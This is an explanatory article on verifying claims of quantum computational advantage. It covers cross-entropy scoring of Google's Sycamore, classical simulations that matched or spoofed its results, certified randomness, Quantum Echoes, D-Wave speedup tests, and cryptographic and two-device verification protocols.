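In random circuit sampling, the tester chooses gates at random, and the box runs the resulting circuit many times and returns the strings it measures. No single string is right or wrong. But an ideal machine would return some strings more often than others, and the tester can check whether the box favours the same ones. *Characterizing Quantum Supremacy in Near-Term Devices* (2016) proposed a score for this based on cross entropy. The linear version, which Google used later, is

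F = 2^n · (average of p(x) over the returned strings x) − 1,

where p(x) is the probability that an ideal machine would return x.

Suppose a circuit on two qubits has four possible strings with ideal probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%.

| What the box prints | Average of p(x) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All four strings equally often | 0.25 | 0 |
| Each string with its ideal probability | 0.365 | 0.46 |
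| Always the likeliest string | 0.5 | 1 |

On large random circuits, an ideal machine scores about 1. If a machine works perfectly in a fraction F of its runs and prints a random string in the rest, it scores about F. The score therefore estimates the fraction of runs without an error, provided that errors produce random strings. One weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that a box that repeats one likely string scores higher than an ideal machine.

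### Google's 53 qubits

Google's 2019 experiment used a 53-qubit processor called Sycamore. The largest circuits had 1,113 single-qubit gates and 430 two-qubit gates. Even if each gate and each final measurement worked 99.6% of the time, only about 0.2% of runs would be free of errors.

Detecting such a low score takes many strings, because the random error in the score is about 1/√m for m strings. Google's *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019) reports a score of 0.00224 ± 0.00018 from 30 million strings. Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years for a task that took Sycamore 200 seconds.

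However, those 30 million strings came from simplified circuits. To score a full circuit, Google would have had to compute p(x) for the strings it returned, which it considered impractical. The researchers therefore divided the qubits into halves and removed 22 of the 35 gates connecting them, which made the circuits feasible to simulate. On smaller circuits, which they could simulate in full, the scores of the simplified and full versions agreed to within about 5%. They assumed this would hold at the largest size.

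*What Have Google's Random Quantum Circuit Simulation Experiments Demonstrated about Quantum Supremacy?* (2020) questions whether Google's error model applies to circuits that nobody had simulated. IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* (July 2026) objects to such extrapolation in general, because noise may behave differently in harder circuits.

A later calculation supported Google's extrapolation. In 2024 Yong Liu and colleagues published exact probabilities for three million strings from a full Sycamore circuit, which a Chinese supercomputer had computed in eight and a half days. The score was 0.00191. The random error for that many strings is about 0.0006, so the score agrees with Google's figure.

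The score is evidence about one device at one size. It doesn't show that any individual string came from the intended computation, since at a score of 0.002 about 998 of every 1,000 strings could be noise.

### How ordinary computers caught up

Yong Liu and colleagues could check Sycamore's strings only because simulation methods had improved, and those improvements also undermined the 10,000-year estimate. IBM had replied in 2019 that a supercomputer with enough disk space could do the same task in two and a half days. *Superconducting Qubits* (2019) puts Sycamore's lead between a thousandfold and a billionfold, depending on the algorithm and hardware assumed for the ordinary computer.

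According to *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2023), several groups have since found algorithms ten orders of magnitude faster than those Google used. That speedup would cut 10,000 years to about half a minute. In 2022, Feng Pan, Keyang Chen and Pan Zhang produced a million independent strings from a 53-qubit Sycamore circuit in 15 hours on 512 graphics processors. They estimated the quality of their simulation at 0.0037, better than Sycamore's on the same scale.

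A program can also score well without doing the whole task. In 2021 Pan and Zhang computed the exact probabilities of about two million strings that all agreed on 32 of their 53 bits, and kept roughly the most likely half. These strings scored 0.739, about 330 times Sycamore's score. A tester who looked only at the score would have been impressed and missed the repeated bits, which are easy to see in the strings themselves.

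Xun Gao and colleagues found a quicker trick that cuts the circuit into separate parts and ignores the gates between them. Their program took under two seconds on a single graphics processor to reach 2% to 12% of the scores from quantum experiments. Its score also falls more slowly than a noisy quantum computer's as the number of qubits grows, so the program could eventually score higher if qubits are added without reducing the noise.

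Later experiments, including one by Google with 70 qubits, used larger circuits and less noisy hardware, but they still don't establish a growth rate. Dorit Aharonov and colleagues proved in 2023 that if each gate has a fixed error rate, an ordinary program can approximately sample from typical noisy random circuits in polynomial time. The polynomial is too large for their method to simulate the experiments in practice, but the result rules out an exponential advantage as circuits grow at the same level of noise.

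### Checks built into the circuit

Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, describe a way to assess a hard circuit without computing its output probabilities. They start with a 64-qubit Clifford circuit, a kind that ordinary computers can simulate quickly. Another 12 qubits check for errors, and the researchers keep only the runs in which these detect none, about one in 2,600. They can then directly measure the easy circuit's fidelity, which is how closely the machine's state matches the ideal one on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured a fidelity of 0.38.

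Next, Martiel and colleagues add 314 gates of another kind, called T gates, which make the circuit hard to simulate. They place these where the checks can't detect them, so the checks still catch the same errors as before. Fidelity falls only because some errors that were harmless in the easy circuit do damage in the hard one, and they estimate that this lowers it by about 0.01 at most. After allowing for statistical uncertainty, they conclude with 95% confidence that the hard circuit's fidelity is at least 0.349.

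This conclusion depends on assumptions about the device, for example that the T gates add no errors of their own. A laboratory can test that on its own machine, but a customer who sees only the returned strings can't, and a dishonest seller could invent successful checks. The method therefore gives good evidence about one device at one size to someone who already trusts its operators.

The first version of the experiment, from July 2026, arranged the qubits in a line. Within weeks, Hidetaka Manabe, Hanfeng Gu and Feng Pan simulated it using about 159 hours of graphics-processor time. Their simulation confirmed the estimated fidelity but also showed that ordinary computers could simulate the circuit. All three are now co-authors of the current version, which arranges the qubits in a ring to block that method.

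### Random numbers with a deadline

*Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that comes much closer to testing a black box. The researchers sent circuits over the internet to a 56-qubit Quantinuum machine and used only the strings it returned and the time it took to respond. They wanted to get random numbers without having to trust the seller. An ordinary program can compute "random" numbers from a starting value that the seller knows, whereas a quantum measurement produces new ones.

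Each circuit was new, and the machine had to return one string for it. To pass, it had to average no more than 2.2 seconds per string and score at least 0.3. It averaged 2.154 seconds over 30,010 strings and scored 0.32 on a random sample of 1,522 of them. Simulating one of these circuits exactly would have taken about 100 seconds on Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer.

With the known methods, the time a partial simulation takes is proportional to the fidelity it achieves. A cheat with four Frontier supercomputers could therefore reach a fidelity of only about 0.09 in 2.2 seconds. To score 0.3, the cheat would have to answer some of the questions on a real quantum computer. Allowing a one-in-a-million chance of error, Liu and colleagues calculate that at least 1,297 of the strings must have come from a quantum computer, which gives 71,313 bits of certified randomness out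 of nearly 1.7 million raw bits.

This result depends on the cheat's computing power. If the cheat had six Frontier supercomputers, the same data would certify almost no randomness at that level of confidence. Liu and colleagues also consider only cheats that either use a quantum computer honestly or run the best known simulations, so a better method of getting high scores could invalidate the result.

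The tester in this experiment also needs a lot of computing power. Scoring the 1,522 strings took the equivalent of about 42 hours on the whole Frontier supercomputer. Adding qubits would make both cheating and checking harder, so this test can't be used on much larger machines. It supports a claim about one device at one size, against a rival with limited computing power.

### Quantum Echoes

Another drawback of random strings is that two perfect quantum computers running the same circuit will return different ones. In October 2025 Google announced an experiment called Quantum Echoes, whose result is a number that any accurate quantum computer should reproduce. The machine runs a circuit forwards, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards and measures another qubit. The average result, called an out-of-time-order correlator, shows how far the disturbance has spread. Google measured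 a second-order version, in which the circuit runs forwards and backwards twice.

*Quantum Advantage* (2026) reports that Google's Willow processor took 2.1 hours per 65-qubit circuit. Google estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would take 3.2 years, about 13,000 times as long. The paper also reports that on 40-qubit circuits, the processor achieved a signal-to-noise ratio of 5.4, while ordinary methods reached 5.3 for one component of the result but only 1.1 for another.

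Google calls this advantage verifiable, but a tester with only an ordinary computer can't verify the 65-qubit results. *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026) uses the better word "reproducible". A matching result from a second quantum computer of a different design would be good evidence for this one output, though machines can share errors just as independently written programs can. Until then, the main reason to trust the 65-qubit results is the machine's performance on smaller circuits, and IBM objects to this kind of extrapolation.

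The estimate of 3.2 years could also turn out to be too high, as the estimate of 10,000 years did. The belief-propagation paper covers one promising method, but another might succeed. *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC$^{(1)}$ in 1D* (2026), from November, gives a polynomial-time algorithm for first-order correlators on a line of qubits. It doesn't cover second-order correlators on a two-dimensional grid, which Google measured. According to *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026), one classical method is accurate enough at first order to prevent any claim of quantum advantage, but higher-order correlators are much more sensitive to the errors it introduces. None of these results overturns Google's estimate for 65 qubits or proves that it will last.

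### D-Wave and the false trend

A comparison at one size can't show that a quantum computer's lead grows. Rønnow, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Defining and detecting quantum speedup*, studied how to test for growth. They define the speedup at problem size N as

S(N) = C(N)/Q(N),

where C(N) is the time an ordinary computer takes and Q(N) the time the quantum device takes. If S(N) keeps rising, the device's advantage grows with size. But this depends on which ordinary algorithm sets C(N).

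| Kind of speedup | What the quantum device is compared with |
|---|---|
| Provable | Every possible ordinary algorithm, with a proof that none does better |
| Strong | The best possible ordinary algorithm, whether or not anyone knows it |
| Plain "quantum speedup" | The best ordinary algorithm available |
| Potential | One particular ordinary algorithm, or a chosen set of them |
| Limited | An ordinary program that follows the same approach as the device |

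Rønnow and colleagues looked for a limited speedup in the D-Wave Two, a machine with 503 working qubits. It was a quantum annealer, a device built to find the lowest-energy arrangement of many tiny magnets, each pointing up or down. Some pairs of magnets have lower energy when they point the same way and others when they point opposite ways, and usually no arrangement gives every pair its lower energy. They compared the machine with simulated annealing, an ordinary computer program that flips simulated magnets at random and gradually becomes less likely to accept flips that raise the energy.

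Neither method finds the best arrangement every time. If a single run succeeds with probability s, the number of runs needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is log(0.01)/log(1 − s), rounded up. For s = 10%, that is 44 runs. Longer runs succeed more often, so the tester has to find the run length that minimises the total time for each problem size.

If the tester doesn't do this, the results can show a speedup that doesn't exist. Suppose an annealer takes exactly as long as an ordinary program on every problem, except that the annealer can't finish in less than 20 microseconds.

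| Magnets | Ordinary program (microseconds) | Annealer (microseconds) | S(N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 16 | 20 | 0.8 |
| 400 | 64 | 64 | 1 |
| 500 | 256 | 256 | 1 |

A tester who stopped at 300 magnets would see S(N) rise sixteenfold and might predict a large advantage at 500. But the rise comes entirely from the annealer running longer than necessary on small problems.

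The D-Wave Two's shortest possible run was 20 microseconds, longer than the best run length at every problem size tested. This should have made its speedup, S(N), appear to grow faster with problem size than it really did. Yet when Rønnow and colleagues compared the times needed to solve a given share of the problems, S(N) rose at first and then fell as the problems got larger. The fall is convincing because the bias works in the other direction.

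They also corrected for hardware. The D-Wave Two used one qubit per magnet, so it had more parts working at once on larger problems. To avoid counting this as a quantum effect, they divided the ordinary program's time by N, as if it had run on an ordinary machine that also grew with the problem.

On individual problems, the annealer was sometimes ten times faster but often at least 100 times slower. In one class, S(N) kept rising for the problems on which the annealer did relatively well. Rønnow and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was a real speedup or an effect of the annealer's minimum run time.

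Their data are evidence about a growth rate only for the sizes they tested and one type of random problem. *Glassy Chimeras could be blind to quantum speedup* (2014) raises the possibility that problems of this type can't reveal an advantage even if there is one. Katzgraber, Hamze and colleagues (2015), in *Seeking Quantum Speedup Through Spin Glasses*, still found no conclusive speedup in the literature and proposed harder test problems.

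### Checking a quantum computation with cryptography

Interactive proofs can be better tests than scores and timings. Every yes-or-no problem that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time is in PSPACE, so Shamir's protocol can in principle verify its answers. But the prover in that protocol may need far more power than a quantum computer has, so an honest machine could fail the test.

*Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (Mahadev, 2018) gives a protocol that an efficient quantum computer can follow and an ordinary computer can check. It relies on a problem called learning with errors, which *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations with Efficient Verifier* (2019) describes as solving a system of noisy linear equations. School algebra would be enough if there were no noise, but nobody knows an efficient method for solving the noisy equations, even with a quantum computer.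 Oded Regev proved that solving the problem would also give a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems in the worst case.

The protocol takes four messages:

1. The tester sends the box an encoded function for each qubit and keeps the secret keys. Some of these functions produce each output from one input and others from two, but the box can't tell which are which without solving the noisy equations.
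2. The box prepares a quantum state that represents the whole computation, applies the functions to it and sends back their outputs. This commits it to a particular state.
3. The tester tosses a coin to choose between a check and a measurement.
4. The box measures its qubits and replies. In a check, the tester confirms that the functions turn the reply into the outputs sent earlier. In a measurement, the tester uses the secret keys to decode the reply.

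The type of function determines which of two measurements the tester obtains from each qubit. This choice is hidden from the box, so the box can't adjust its replies to match. The decoded results show whether the state represents a computation with the claimed answer. After enough repetitions, a false answer has a negligible chance of passing.

That guarantee holds only if learning with errors is hard for quantum computers and the box is no more powerful than an efficient quantum computer. A box that could solve the noisy equations could cheat in Mahadev's protocol, so it is a poor test for a device whose seller claims it can do more than a quantum computer. In the sum-check protocol, a false claim almost always fails even if the box has unlimited power.

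Passing is evidence that one output is correct, the machine's answer to the tester's question. Unlike cross-entropy scoring, the protocol doesn't require the tester to simulate the machine, so the tester's work grows only polynomially with the size of the computation. The tester could therefore check answers from computations too large for any supercomputer to calculate a cross-entropy score.

### Two devices that can't communicate

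In *Classical command of quantum systems via rigidity of CHSH games* (2012), Ben Reichardt, Falk Unger and Umesh Vazirani avoid the cryptographic assumption by using two devices. CHSH is the two-box game described earlier, in which entanglement raises the best possible winning rate from 75% to about 85%. A thousand rounds are enough to tell these rates apart, because a pair without entanglement would win about 750, give or take 14, and an ideal entangled pair about 854.

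"Rigidity" means that the best strategy is essentially unique. If two devices win almost as often as quantum mechanics allows, they must share entangled particles and measure them in essentially one way. The tester can therefore learn what is happening inside the devices from their answers alone.

The tester then uses these known measurements to carry out a computation. In some rounds both devices play the game, and in others one plays while the other performs a step of the computation. A device that receives game questions has no information about what the other is doing, so it has to play properly every time. The tester uses that device's answers to check the other's step of the computation.

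This test assumes that quantum mechanics is correct and that the devices don't communicate while it is running. It doesn't assume any limit on their computing power. A tester can prevent communication by keeping the devices far apart and demanding answers before light could travel between them, which takes 3.3 microseconds per kilometre. But a customer who rents both devices over the internet doesn't know where they are. Liu and colleagues chose random circuits partly because tests of this kind are hard to enforce when someone else controls the devices.

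The original protocol also needed far too many resources to run. Andrea Coladangelo and colleagues later estimated that a computation with g gates would require at least about g^8192, which is polynomial but grows even faster than the n^1000 that Recht objected to. In 2017 they reduced this to about g·log g. As in Mahadev's protocol, passing the test supports one answer at a time.

Games can also test a growing advantage directly. Swayne (2026) reports in *Game On* that Quantinuum researchers have demonstrated an exponentially growing quantum advantage in a game whose results are efficient to verify. Because checking is efficient, the test can continue at sizes where cross-entropy scoring would fail. A better program overturned Google's 10,000-year estimate, but none could overturn this result if there is also a proven limit on how well ordinary strategies can do. The machine has played at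 only a finite number of sizes, however, so it could fall behind at larger ones if its errors increase.
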